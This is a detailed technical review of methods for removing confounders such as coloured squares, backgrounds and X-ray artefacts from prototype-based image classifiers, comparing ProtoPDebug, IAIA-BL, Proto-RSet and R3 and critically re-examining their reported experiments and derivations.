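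These values apply to activations based on the distance between vectors. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues replaced that distance in ProtoPNet with a similarity based on angles and found that training became much less sensitive to its settings. If the activation were simply the cosine of the angle, it could never exceed 1, and the penalty would push weakest on prototypes that nearly match the example patch and strongest on those at a right angle to it, so a weight of 100 would have a quite different effect.

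### The derivation from the old network

Bontempelli and colleagues derive the two losses from a stricter problem. They want the corrected network to stay as close as possible to the old one, so that it keeps what it has learned, but to activate little or not at all on the forbidden patches:

minimise D(new, old)² such that the new network is consistent with the forbidden patches

The squared distance D² between two networks is the sum of the squared changes in the backbone's parameters, the prototypes, and the final layer's weights. The order of the prototypes is arbitrary, so the formula first pairs new prototypes with old ones to make the total change as small as possible.

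The derivation then replaces the strict condition with a penalty, the forgetting loss, because a hard constraint is difficult to optimise. It also simplifies the distance by focusing on the part that involves the prototypes. Activation rises as distance falls, so keeping a new prototype close to a good old one is similar to keeping its activation on that concept high. This leads to the remembering loss, which uses approved patches in place of the old prototypes.

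The final loss no longer contains the distance to the old network. The remembering loss is the only new term that preserves earlier knowledge, and it covers only what a person has approved. Its weight was 0 in both bird experiments. Starting from the previous round's network and freezing the backbone kept the changes moderate, but the loss did not penalise useful prototypes for drifting away. In the test with coloured squares, the forbidden patches were available from the start of training, so there was no earlier corrected network to stay close to. The derivation therefore motivates the losses but does not guarantee that fine-tuning will preserve the old network.

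### The settings used in the experiments

The researchers ran three tests. The first used five bird species, three of which had coloured squares in their training photographs. The second used twenty species with natural backgrounds, and the researchers corrected five of them. The third used chest X-rays with or without signs of COVID-19. The forgetting loss averages over all classes, so its effective strength depends on how many there are.

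| Setting | Coloured squares | Natural backgrounds | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | VGG-16 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
| Number of classes | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| Forgetting weight λf | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| λf divided by the number of classes | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Remembering weight λr | 0 | 0 | 0, then 0.01 |
| Batch size | 20 | 128 | 20 |

By the published formula, one forbidden patch with the same activation thus counted 20 times as much in the X-ray test as in the test with natural backgrounds. If someone reused the weight of 100 in a classifier for 200 species, the factor per class would be only 0.5. The cross-entropy reward for using a confounder also shrinks as each class becomes a smaller share of the data, so the balance between these two terms can stay about the same. But if a person forbids patches for only a few classes, the forgetting loss as a whole becomes a smaller part of the total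 loss.

All the networks had two prototypes per class, since Bontempelli and colleagues found no benefit from more. This makes inspection quick, but in their test with coloured squares, both prototypes of a class sometimes learned the square. Deleting them would have left the class with no prototypes, whereas the forgetting loss can move both away from the square and keep them in use.

Freezing the backbone directs the correction to the prototypes. If the whole backbone could change, the optimiser might lower the penalty by altering the features of the forbidden patch, which would affect every other feature too. The appendix lists the two small layers after the backbone separately from the frozen part, so they may have kept training, which would also have changed the vectors of the forbidden patches. The published code saves the patches as images, so it can recompute their vectors with the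 current network.

The learning rate for the prototypes fell to 15% of its previous value every four epochs (passes through the training images), so after eight epochs it was about 2% of the original rate. Most of the penalty's effect on the prototypes therefore has to come early in each run.

For the clustering and separation terms, the researchers borrowed a more stable version from IAIA-BL, the mammography method. They describe it as averaging over the three closest prototypes instead of using only the closest. This cannot be true of the clustering term, because it involves only the prototypes of the image's own class, and each class has two. They presumably meant the three closest patches.

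The clustering weight was 0.5 and the separation weight 0.08. In the last X-ray round, the researchers cut both to a quarter of these values and switched on the remembering loss, to shift training from avoiding very bad prototypes to adjusting partly wrong ones. They took approved patches even from images on which a prototype had an activation of about zero, so that the loss would raise that activation. They took forbidden patches only from images with a noticeable activation, because patches with less activation did not affect the classification.

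A remembering weight of 0.01 is surprisingly small. With two classes, it multiplies the lowest activation by 0.005, while the highest forbidden activation is multiplied by 100. The remembering loss also pulls weakly on a prototype that is far from the approved patch, which is when a strong pull would be most useful. Even so, performance fell when the researchers repeated the last two rounds without this loss. Their account of that comparison doesn't quite match the stated settings, because the third round's result also changed, which implies that the loss was already active then and not only in the last round.

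### Training without projection

Bontempelli and colleagues switched off projection for all the methods they compared, because projection pulls prototypes towards confounders, which would have put the uncorrected ProtoPNet at a disadvantage.

Projection could also undo the penalty in one step. For example, the forgetting loss might move an auklet prototype to a squared distance of 1 from the nearest blue square, while the nearest patch of an auklet's head is at 1.5. Projection would then replace the prototype with the square, because it picks the closest patch regardless of the loss, and the activation on the square would jump from 0.69 to the maximum. Patches of strong confounders are especially likely to be the closest because they are numerous and nearly identical. ProtoPDebug does not exclude patches that resemble the forbidden ones from projection, though doing so would be a natural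 addition.

Without projection, a person can see only the patches that resemble a prototype, not the prototype itself. If the closest patches show a head and a wing, the prototype may lie between the two, and no picture would represent it.

*ProtoEEGNet* (2023), which describes a prototype network for detecting signs of epilepsy in recordings of brain activity, gives another reason for projection. It stops prototypes from ending up in a region of the feature space unconnected to the training data. This matters more with a forgetting loss, which falls as a prototype moves away from the forbidden patch in any direction, even toward regions with no real patches. A prototype there would activate weakly on every image and contribute almost nothing. In the X-ray test, one of the two prototypes for each class had an activation of about zero. This was already true before the first correction, so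 the forgetting loss cannot have been the original cause.

Some evidence suggests that prototypes can stay interpretable without projection. *ProtoSolo* (2025) presents a network that relies on the activation of a single prototype, and reports tests including versions trained without projection. The prototypes in those versions still closely matched image features, and their highlighted boxes covered more of the bird than with projection. However, those networks had no penalty pushing prototypes away from parts of the training data. The clustering term alone tends to keep prototypes close to real patches, so the result doesn't show what happens when a strong forgetting loss opposes that term.

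In most ProtoPNets, prototypes are projected only occasionally. Chen and colleagues did it every ten epochs and let the prototypes move freely in between. One compromise is to fine-tune without projection, then project once at the end and inspect the prototypes again. If projection has moved one onto a confounder, the person inspecting them would at least see it before anyone used the classifier.

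### How far the protection extends

Bontempelli and colleagues claim that the forgetting loss prevents the network from relearning the same confounder, but it protects only against patches whose vectors are close to those of the examples.

The weight determines how close they must be. Suppose a variant of the blue square, perhaps darker or partly hidden, is at a squared distance of 10 from the only forbidden patch. In the five-class test, a prototype exactly on this variant would add 1.9 to the loss. Classifying all the auklets perfectly instead of guessing would lower the average cross-entropy by only about 0.3, so the penalty exceeds the likely reward even at this distance, although the clustering term may add to the incentive to use the variant.

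A penalty that reaches this far can also affect useful features. The formula penalises a grey wing as much as a darker sky if their vectors are at the same distance from the forbidden patch. If a person forbids a patch of sea that contains a wingtip, the loss also discourages prototypes for wingtips. A smaller weight would reduce this damage but let more variants through.

Penalising one confounder does not specifically discourage unrelated ones. For example, forbidding branches penalises a prototype for the sea no more than a prototype for a head at the same distance from the forbidden patches. Correcting one confounder can even make the network more likely to rely on another, since it has to find new evidence for the class. ProtoPDebug therefore needs repeated rounds of correction.

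Later training can undo the protection, because the trained classifier contains no record of the forbidden patches. If a hospital updates it with new X-rays and the ordinary ProtoPNet loss, a prototype could return to the confounder. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep the cut-outs and include the forgetting loss in every later training run.

The loss discourages prototypes from responding to the concept but does not prevent it. The activation is positive at every distance, so the penalty never reaches zero, and training balances it against the other loss terms. If a confounder is useful enough, or the penalty's weight is too small, a prototype may keep responding to it. The Proto-RSet software of Donnelly and colleagues reports when it cannot remove a prototype, but ProtoPDebug gives no such warning, so users have to find failed corrections at the next inspection. Neither the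 correction nor the inspection would catch a confounder that the heatmaps miss, such as compression traces.

### The relation to the pixel penalty

In an appendix, Bontempelli and colleagues describe their forgetting loss as a "lifted" version of the separation term. The separation term runs over training images, while the forgetting loss runs over classes and uses a person's feedback on each. They draw the same parallel between the remembering loss and the clustering term.

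They also try to show mathematically that the pixel penalty of IAIA-BL imposes similar constraints. The argument considers only the part of that penalty that concerns prototypes of the image's own class. It bounds the sum over all irrelevant pixels by the highest activation on any irrelevant patch, then replaces that activation with the negative squared distance:

max [(1 − m) · act(p, q)] becomes −min [(1 − m) · d²]

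Here q is a patch of the image and m is the share of it that a person has marked as relevant. The formula in the appendix equates activation with negative squared distance. Both fall as the squared distance rises, so they rank patches in the same order, but their values differ. At a squared distance of 1, the activation is 0.69 and the negative squared distance is −1.

The factor (1 − m) makes the difference more serious because both products are 0 for a fully relevant patch, where m is 1. Suppose an image has one fully relevant patch and one irrelevant patch at a squared distance of 0.01 from a prototype. The activation formula takes the larger of 4.6 and 0, so it uses the irrelevant patch. The distance formula takes the smaller of 0.01 and 0, so it uses the relevant patch and gives a penalty of 0, even though the prototype almost exactly matches the irrelevant one. To keep the original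 meaning, the minimum would have to run over the irrelevant patches only.

The bound before this replacement is also incorrect. It multiplies the highest activation by the square root of the number of prototypes, which is about 3.2 for a network with ten. But a single prototype with an activation of 1 in all 49 cells of an entirely irrelevant image would have a penalty of 7. A correct bound would also have to depend on the size of the map.

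These errors don't affect training, because the software never uses the derivation. But they mean the appendix supports only an analogy between the two penalties, not a mathematical equivalence, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

### Risks that come with human feedback

One of the three risks that Bontempelli and colleagues name is that a prototype may represent something people can't recognise, so nobody can judge whether to forbid it. They note that projection already addresses this, although they didn't use it in their experiments. They also suggest supplying examples of desirable concepts during training and adding loss terms that steer the network towards them.

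Explanations may also leak private information. ProtoPDebug shows its users parts of the training images, which in a medical application come from patients. Forbidden patches remain stored as images after the session, so a hospital has to protect them as well as the original X-rays.

Finally, malicious annotators could corrupt the network. They might forbid the features that indicate a disease, or approve a confounder so that the remembering loss strengthens it. The researchers recommend restricting access to trusted annotators, which would address both this risk and the leak of private data. But that is hard to reconcile with recruiting anonymous participants online, as they did for the bird photographs. Their rule that eight of ten participants must agree gives some protection against a single saboteur, but less against an honest mistake that most laypeople would make, such as taking an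 unfamiliar but medically important shadow on an X-ray for an artefact.

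## Tests of the example-patch penalty

Bontempelli and colleagues found that ProtoPDebug did better than an uncorrected ProtoPNet on birds with coloured squares, birds in natural surroundings and chest X-rays. In a later comparison by Donnelly and colleagues on 200 bird species, ProtoPDebug was slow, its effect on accuracy varied widely, and some prototypes still showed squares afterwards.

Bontempelli and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall for each class. Precision is the share of images assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's images that the network correctly identifies.

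F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A class with a recall of 0.9 but a precision of 0.3 has an F1 of 0.45, so a network can't score well by assigning most images to one class. The macro average is the mean F1 over all classes.

### Coloured squares on five species

For the first test, the researchers used the first five species in CUB-200: the black-footed, Laysan and sooty albatrosses, the groove-billed ani and the crested auklet. They pasted a square of fixed size at a random position into every training photograph of the black-footed albatross, the Laysan albatross and the auklet, using a different colour for each species. They added no squares to the photographs of the other two species or to the 132 test photographs. Each species had 30 training photographs, which the researchers rotated, skewed and sheared to make 900.

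ProtoPDebug received one cut-out of each of the three squares before training. IAIA-BL, which penalises activation outside a mask, received masks for different shares of the training images.

| Network | Feedback | F1 on the clean test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet trained with squares | None | Far below the network trained without squares |
| IAIA-BL | 3 masks | No better than the uncorrected ProtoPNet |
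| IAIA-BL | Masks on 5%, 20% or 100% of images | Better with more masks, but never level with the network trained without squares |
| ProtoPDebug | 3 cut-outs | Level with the network trained without squares |

All the networks classified the training photographs almost perfectly after 15 epochs, so only the clean test photographs showed which networks depended on the squares. The researchers plotted averages over repeated runs (15 according to the text, 17 according to the caption) but did not list the values.

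ProtoPDebug needed only three examples to undo the damage from the squares, which is a strong result, but the test is close to the easiest case for it. All squares of one colour look the same, so a single cut-out represents them well. Sky and foliage vary too much for one patch to represent them all.

The comparison with IAIA-BL is harder to interpret because its penalty may have been too weak. Bontempelli and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.001, the value from the mammography study. If the square fills one cell of the 7-by-7 grid, then by the published formula each extra unit of activation on the square in every auklet photograph adds about 0.005 to the average loss. The same unit adds 20 to ProtoPDebug's penalty and can lower the average cross-entropy by as much as 0.3. Early in training, this reduction in cross-entropy is about 60 times as large as the IAIA-BL penalty, though it shrinks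 as the network becomes more confident. The two would balance at a weight of roughly 0.05 to 0.07. The researchers tried 0.001, 0.01, 1 and 100, but nothing in that range.

A larger weight would cause a different problem, because IAIA-BL also penalises prototypes of other classes for activating anywhere in the image. In this test, each image has eight such prototypes. If each has an activation of 0.2 across the whole image, together they add about 360 to the penalty before weighting, while a prototype that matches the square perfectly adds at most about 290. A weight large enough to stop prototypes from activating on the squares would therefore also heavily penalise prototypes unrelated to the squares. This may be why the researchers got inconsistent results with other weights. A version of IAIA-BL without the penalty on other classes' prototypes would have been a fairer test of masks against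 example patches.

The researchers chose the competitor's weight of 0.001 by F1 on the test photographs, averaged over three runs. Tuning on test data usually makes a method look better than it is, so this choice favoured the competitor and cannot explain ProtoPDebug's lead. The researchers do not explain how they chose ProtoPDebug's weight of 100.

They also left out the alternative that takes the least work, which is to delete the square prototypes and refit the final layer. They say this cannot work when both of a species' prototypes have learned the square, as happened in some of their networks. To examine the case where only one has learned it, they trained a network with an extra loss term meant to keep a species' prototypes apart. (As printed, the term is always zero because it includes each prototype's distance to itself, so the code presumably differs.) One prototype then activated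 on the square and the other on something irrelevant, so the remaining prototype would have been useless after the deletion. Their evidence is a pair of activation maps, with no accuracy figures. With two prototypes per species, one confounder can easily leave no useful prototypes. The networks of Donnelly and colleagues had 8 to 16 per species, so some useful ones are more likely to remain.

ProtoPDebug occasionally learned a prototype for water in this test. None of the three forbidden patches showed water, so the penalty did not discourage it.

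### Natural backgrounds

The second test used repeated rounds of feedback to address such natural confounders. Bontempelli and colleagues trained a network on the 20 species whose results seemed to depend most on the background, and corrected the five worst cases. The feedback came from the groups of ten laypeople who sorted highlighted patches into bird and background.

The first correction removed most of the network's branch and sky prototypes. But the sea then appeared as a new prototype for the black-footed albatross, so the researchers corrected the network again.

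The researchers measured F1 and weighted activation precision, the share of a prototype's strongest activation that falls on the bird. Each pair of precision values in the table gives one value for each of a species' two prototypes.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Activation precision before | Activation precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.84 |
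| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| **Published average** | **0.56** | **0.69** | **0.68** | **0.90** |

The published average activation precision before correction, 0.68, matches the average for only the first prototype of each species. The average over all ten prototypes is 0.72, so the improvement is 18 percentage points, not 22. The improvement is still large, and nine of the ten prototypes improved.

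The gain in F1 is less even, with the flycatcher and the violetear accounting for about four fifths of it. The seaside sparrow's prototypes moved almost completely onto the bird, yet its F1 barely changed. Moving a prototype off the background removes bad evidence, but the part of the bird that replaces it may not distinguish the species. Sparrows look much alike, whereas few birds resemble the violetear, a green hummingbird.

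After the correction, the two prototypes of each species had equal or nearly equal activation precision. The violetear's went from 0.27 and 0.93 to 0.89 each. This close agreement across all five species suggests that the two prototypes often ended up on the same part of the bird. If so, the correction replaced a bad prototype with a near-duplicate of the good one, which helps accuracy but adds little to the explanation. *Diverse by Design* (2026) proposes a measure that would detect this by calculating how much the areas of two prototypes overlap when both represent the same body part. Two wing prototypes count as redundant only if they cover the same piece of the wing.

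Chance may explain part of the improvement in F1. The researchers had selected these species for a large gap in F1 between networks trained with and without backgrounds. Some of that gap was probably bad luck in one training run and would have shrunk in any further run. The researchers could have measured this effect by giving a network the same extra training without the penalty, but they report no such control. They also don't report how much the results of this test vary between runs. With only about 28 test photographs per species, changing a few predictions noticeably changes a species' F1.

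The test photographs also appear to be the altered ones the researchers used to select the species, with each bird pasted onto another species' background. If so, the gain shows that the corrected network classifies birds better against unfamiliar backgrounds, but not that it improved on ordinary photographs, where the usual background is still a helpful clue.

Each annotator needed about 25 minutes to judge the patches from all three rounds, but ten people judged every patch, so the total was a little over four hours. If drawing a mask takes one minute, one person could mask all 150 original training photographs of the five species in two and a half hours. Example patches therefore save labour here only if one person's judgement is enough. The advantage grows with the number of photographs, because a larger collection needs more masks but not more prototypes.

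The researchers did not run IAIA-BL on these photographs or on the X-rays, so their evidence that example patches work better than masks comes only from the coloured squares.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

The third test used the X-ray collections that DeGrave and colleagues had shown to be confounded. Bontempelli and colleagues simplified the task to distinguishing COVID-19 patients from people without lung disease. They trained on 250 positive and 7,390 negative images, then tested on 597 positive and 1,147 negative images from other hospitals. Members of the laboratory gave the feedback themselves.

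F1 rose from 0.26 for the uncorrected ProtoPNet to 0.54 in the fourth round, after three corrections. The corrected network's predictions were more balanced than those of the uncorrected one, which had classified far too many patients as positive.

The researchers do not specify which kind of F1 they used for this test, and how good these scores are depends on the kind. They probably used the macro average, because a network that overpredicts the positive class would not have such a low ordinary F1 for that class. A few simple strategies give the following macro averages on this test set.

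| Strategy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Call every image positive | 0.26 |
| Call every image negative | 0.40 |
| Toss a coin for each image | 0.49 |

The uncorrected network was no better than labeling every patient positive, and the corrected one was only slightly better than chance. The correction removed a severe bias but did not produce a useful detector. The researchers call the evaluation preliminary.

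The bias towards "positive" is surprising, given that only 3% of the training images were positive. The network may have learned to recognise features specific to the single American hospital that supplied the negative images. X-rays from elsewhere lack those features, so the negative prototype would hardly activate on them and the network would label them positive by default. In that case, penalising prototypes for activating on the edges of the image would help even if the network learned little about lungs.

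Much of the final score also depended on the remembering loss. When the researchers repeated the last two rounds without it, F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in the third round and from 0.54 to 0.40 in the fourth. Both lower scores are worse than a coin toss. A network that called every image negative would also score 0.40, although other patterns of error could produce the same score. The tested network had one active prototype per class, which left it with few alternatives. In this test, it needed examples of what to look for in addition to the penalty on confounders.

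The change of hospitals makes this test harder and more realistic than the ones on birds, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it cannot expose a shortcut that also works on the new images.

### The comparison at Duke University

Donnelly and colleagues compared ProtoPDebug with their own method, Proto-RSet, on the network from their user study. The network had 1,509 prototypes for 200 bird species, 100 of them with coloured squares. Each of the 31 accepted participants had listed prototypes to remove, 80.8 on average. The researchers applied every method to every list and measured the change in accuracy on validation photographs without squares. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the 31 lists.

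| Method | Computing time in minutes | Change in accuracy in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Setting the weights to 0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Setting the weights to 0, then retraining the final layer with a penalty on them | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

ProtoPDebug took about 45 times as long as Proto-RSet. The comparison favors ProtoPDebug in one respect, because its time covers a single round of training, while Proto-RSet's covers all the updates in a user's session. Three rounds of ProtoPDebug would take almost five hours. But Proto-RSet's 2.1 minutes seem to leave out the initial calculation of the set of final layers, which took up to 20 minutes in the researchers' other experiments. The speedup would therefore be less than 45-fold for someone who edits a network only once. In the much smaller tests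 of Bontempelli and colleagues, a run of ProtoPDebug took between 5 and 30 minutes.

ProtoPDebug has the best average accuracy in the table, but its results vary so widely that the average means little. The average's 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +5 points, so ProtoPDebug could be better or worse than the alternatives. The spread matters more to a user, who gets one network rather than the average of 31. If the results follow a bell curve, about one user in six would get a network at least 9.6 points less accurate than before. A user with clean validation images could discard a bad run and train again, but a user whose images all contain the confounder would have no reliable way to recognise a bad run.

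The results probably vary because ProtoPDebug's training changes the prototypes, so small differences between the lists can lead to quite different networks. Proto-RSet and the other two methods change only the final layer.

### Why removing the squares did not raise accuracy

None of the four methods clearly improved accuracy on clean photographs, although the aim was to remove a harmful confounder. This seems to contradict the five-species test, in which ProtoPDebug restored the performance lost to the squares.

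The number of affected prototypes can explain much of the difference. In the five-species test, both of a species' prototypes could represent the square, which left the network with almost no evidence when the square was missing. In the Duke network, only about 2% of the prototypes clearly represented a square, and most species had several others. A square prototype activates weakly on a photograph without a square, so deleting it barely changes that photograph's scores. Zeroing lowered accuracy because the participants had also removed many prototypes that did not represent squares.

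Clean photographs show whether the network has enough evidence without the confounder, but not whether a misplaced confounder would mislead it. Testing that requires photographs with the wrong square, such as a Laysan albatross with a square in the auklet's colour. When Nauta and colleagues tested their skin-lesion network in this way, the edit helped far more than it did on the ordinary test images. Neither Bontempelli and colleagues nor Donnelly and colleagues report such a test. An edit that appears to gain nothing in the Duke comparison might have prevented many errors on such photographs.

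### Confounded prototypes that remained

Donnelly and colleagues also checked whether the edited networks still had prototypes on the squares. They randomly picked one of the participants who had found all 27 clearly confounded prototypes and ran both methods on that person's list. They then counted the prototypes in each edited network whose bounding box lay mostly on a square.

| | Original network | After ProtoPDebug | After Proto-RSet |
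|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded prototypes | At least 34 | 21 | 7 |
| Share of all prototypes | At least 2.3% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Total number of prototypes | 1,509 | About 330 | About 1,400 |

The total number of prototypes in each edited network can be calculated from the published counts and percentages. These totals differ so much that the percentages alone are misleading. The share of prototypes that were confounded was about 13 times as high after ProtoPDebug as after Proto-RSet, but the number was three times as high. ProtoPDebug cut the number of confounded prototypes by more than a third compared with the original network, but their share rose because the total number of prototypes fell to less than a quarter of the original.

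Donnelly and colleagues do not explain the smaller total. Perhaps many prototypes ended up on the same training patch and the researchers counted each patch once. The figures for the original network fit this explanation. Its settings specify 14 prototypes for each of 200 species, or 2,800 in all, but the researchers report 1,509.

Having fewer prototypes overall could make the remaining square prototypes more harmful. With about 330 prototypes, a species has fewer than two on average, so a square prototype may provide most of the evidence for its species. In a network with seven prototypes per species, six others also contribute evidence. The final-layer weights of the 21 and the 7 square prototypes would show whether the remaining ones are more harmful, but the researchers report only the counts.

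The seven prototypes that Proto-RSet left were the ones the participant had overlooked. Even if ProtoPDebug also kept all seven, another 14 either stayed on squares despite the penalty or moved onto them during training. This is evidence against Bontempelli and colleagues' claim that the forgetting loss prevents relapse, though it comes from one participant's list and a single training run.

### Differences between the two set-ups

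Donnelly and colleagues used the forgetting loss with its published weight of 100 but took the other settings from their own network. Several of these settings differ from those Bontempelli and colleagues used when they tested the loss.

| Setting | Bontempelli and colleagues, coloured squares | Donnelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Species, and how many had squares | 5, 3 | 200, 100 |
| Prototypes per species | 2 | 14 |
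| Activation | Based on distance | Based on the angle between vectors |
| Backbone | Frozen | Trained together with the prototypes |
| Projection | Switched off | Repeated during training |
| Forgetting weight divided by number of classes | 20 | 0.5 |

Projection is the most likely cause of the remaining squares. The training photographs still contained squares, so projection could undo the penalty's effect by moving a prototype back onto a square.

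The angle-based activation may also have weakened the penalty. If the loss uses the cosine of the angle, its gradient is about six times smaller for a prototype with a similarity of 0.99 to a square than for one with a similarity of 0.5.

The lower weight per class probably matters less, because the reward for using a square shrinks proportionally. But the forgetting loss acts on one prototype per species at a time, so with 14 prototypes it can take many more training steps to reach all the confounded ones.

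ProtoPDebug also had only one round of correction, although it was designed for several. A second round might have removed many of the 21 prototypes, but it would have taken another hour and a half of computing.

These differences do not make the Duke comparison unfair, because most ProtoPNets use projection, and a hospital that wants each prototype to correspond to a real image cannot switch it off. The comparison is a reasonable estimate of what happens when someone adds the forgetting loss to an existing training procedure without retuning. It is weaker evidence of what the loss could achieve with settings chosen for it.

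Both groups compared their own method with a competitor's, and both ran the competitor with a weight taken from an earlier study of a different task. Developers know their own method best and spend more effort on making it work. Bontempelli and colleagues at least tried other weights for IAIA-BL. Donnelly and colleagues mention no such search for ProtoPDebug. A search would have taken a long time, since each of the 31 lists needed its own run of an hour and a half.

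The differences in speed and the guarantee for named prototypes depend least on tuning. Retraining part of a deep network will always take longer than solving a small problem in the final layer, and a weight fixed at 0 stays at 0. The accuracy results and the count of remaining squares could change with better settings.

### Later work

The Duke comparison appears to be the only independent test of the forgetting loss. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with natural backgrounds or X-rays, the two closest to practical use.

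Later research on the same problem has mostly used other methods. *Diverse by Design* returns to masks, combining a loss that penalises prototypes for activating outside a foreground mask, much as IAIA-BL does, with a separate contrast term. *Personalized Interpretability*, by Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), including ProtoPDebug developers Bontempelli, Teso and Passerini, lets users split prototypes that mix several concepts instead of forbidding them outright.

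## Replacing prototypes with human ratings, and splitting mixed ones

A penalty on forbidden patches pushes a prototype away from a confounder but doesn't determine where it ends up. In *But that's not why*, Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022) measured how often such prototypes moved to another part of the background. They added a term much like the forgetting loss to a ProtoPNet for 200 bird species. A program simulated the user by rejecting every prototype whose box lay entirely outside the bird's outline in CUB-200.

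At the start, about 206 of the 2,000 prototypes lay entirely on background. After one round of training, 38 to 77 did, and none showed the same patch as before. The number came close to zero after five rounds. Every round began with projection, so projection does not always undo the effect of such a penalty.

The backgrounds were probably weak confounders, though. When the researchers disabled the background prototypes and refitted the final layer, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 77.6%, which was not a statistically significant change. Pushing the prototypes away lowered accuracy further, to 74.9% after five rounds and a refit, but it increased the number of prototypes that overlapped the bird by at least 75% from 1,077 to 1,583.

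R3, a later method, uses human ratings to choose where a prototype should go. Another, YoursProtoP, splits prototypes that mix two concepts, so that a user can remove one concept and keep the other.

### Learning a reward from ratings

Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) introduced R3, named after the three steps in their paper's title, *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*. They showed online workers photographs of birds, each overlaid with one prototype's heatmap, and asked for a rating from 1 to 5.

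| Rating | Share of the highlighted region that lies on the bird |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 80% |
| 4 | 50% to 80% |
| 3 | 20% to 50% |
| 2 | Up to 20% |
| 1 | None |

Workers could then add or subtract a point, depending on how characteristic the highlighted body part was. Six workers rated each of the 700 heatmaps. The researchers averaged the ratings for each heatmap and used 500 heatmaps for training and the other 200 for testing.

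The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons by pairing the heatmaps with one another and recording which had the higher rating. They dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than half a point, which left about 49,000 comparisons for training. A separate neural network, the reward model, takes a photograph and a heatmap and produces a reward r between 0 and 1. It learns from the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts two rewards into the probability that people prefer heatmap a to heatmap b:

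P(a preferred to b) = exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b))

Because both rewards lie between 0 and 1, this probability cannot exceed 73%. Training therefore pushes the rewards of clearly good and clearly bad heatmaps towards opposite ends of the scale. The ranking is still meaningful, but a reward of 0.5 does not correspond to a rating of 3.

The reward model ranked 90.1% of about 14,000 test comparisons correctly. These comparisons probably also left out pairs with similar ratings, in which case accuracy on such pairs would be lower.

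The rubric mostly measures how much a heatmap overlaps with the bird, which could have been computed from CUB-200's segmentation masks without raters. The approach is more useful for datasets without masks, where rating 500 heatmaps could replace drawing thousands of masks.

### Moving a prototype towards better patches

The reweighing step applies to prototypes whose average reward, over the training images of their class, is below a threshold of 0.35 or 0.40. It changes only the prototype vector, to maximise

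Σ over images i of the class [ rᵢ / (100 · dᵢ² + 1) ]

Here dᵢ is the distance between the prototype and the closest patch in image i, and rᵢ is the reward for the prototype's heatmap on that image. The sum grows when the prototype moves closer to the patches it matched in images with good heatmaps.

This can't move a prototype off the background, because only the closest patch in each image counts. For a prototype on the sea, the closest patch in nearly every seabird photograph is more sea, so the birds' heads have no influence. A low reward weakens the prototype's attraction to the sea but can't reverse it, because rewards are never negative.

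Even a photograph without any sea hardly helps. A patch's pull on the prototype is the gradient of its term in the sum. If the reward r is held fixed, the gradient's length is 200 · d · r / (100 · d² + 1)². The distances and rewards below are illustrative.

| Prototype | Closest patch in the photograph | Squared distance | Reward | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the sea | Sea | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
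| On the sea | Head, in a photograph without sea | 1 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| On the edge of a wing | Middle of the wing | 0.01 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| On the edge of a wing | Water beside the wing | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The sea patch pulls the first prototype 28 times as hard as the head does, even though its reward is much lower. The wing-edge prototype, by contrast, already has good patches nearby and moves towards them. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in practice, where the step was more likely to improve prototypes rated 2 or higher and did not change those rated 1.

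### Replacing the worst prototypes

R3 therefore discards prototypes whose average reward is below a second, lower threshold, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 depending on the network. It also discards a prototype that duplicates the patch of another prototype of the same class. To replace a discarded prototype, the software picks a random patch from a random training image of the class and calculates its average reward as a prototype. It keeps the patch if the reward exceeds an acceptance threshold of 0.40 to 0.50 and no other prototype already uses the patch. Otherwise, it picks another patch. Li and colleagues found that searching for the patch with the highest reward took longer and produced less varied prototypes.

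The paper's algorithm moves prototypes before replacing them, but its results tables list replacement first. According to Li and colleagues' conference slides, a suboptimal prototype's predicted reward determines whether it is replaced or moved. If no prototype received both edits, R3 edited between 44% and 56% of the prototypes in each bird network. In a VGG-19 with 2,000 prototypes, for example, it replaced 384 and moved 644.

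In the last step, the developers retrain the network with the ordinary ProtoPNet loss. Until then, the backbone and final layer are adapted to the old prototypes.

### Results on birds and cars

The table gives the results for 200 bird species. Each network had ten prototypes per species unless the table gives another number. Activation precision is the weighted version that Bontempelli and colleagues introduced.

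| Backbone | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: before retraining | Accuracy: after retraining | Average reward: original, final | Activation precision: original, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, 5 per species | 76.3% | 62.8% | 77.8% | 0.61, 0.71 | 70.3%, 86.6% |
| VGG-19 | 77.6% | 50.4% | 79.6% | 0.46, 0.67 | 63.1%, 81.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7% | 58.1% | 80.2% | 0.40, 0.54 | 85.6%, 92.2% |
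| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 56.4% | 80.3% | 0.36, 0.54 | 71.5%, 83.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 54.7% | 80.4% | 0.48, 0.58 | 66.2%, 89.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8% | 62.8% | 79.5% | 0.48, 0.56 | 82.6%, 87.6% |
| All six combined | 82.9% | 70.5% | 84.4% | | |

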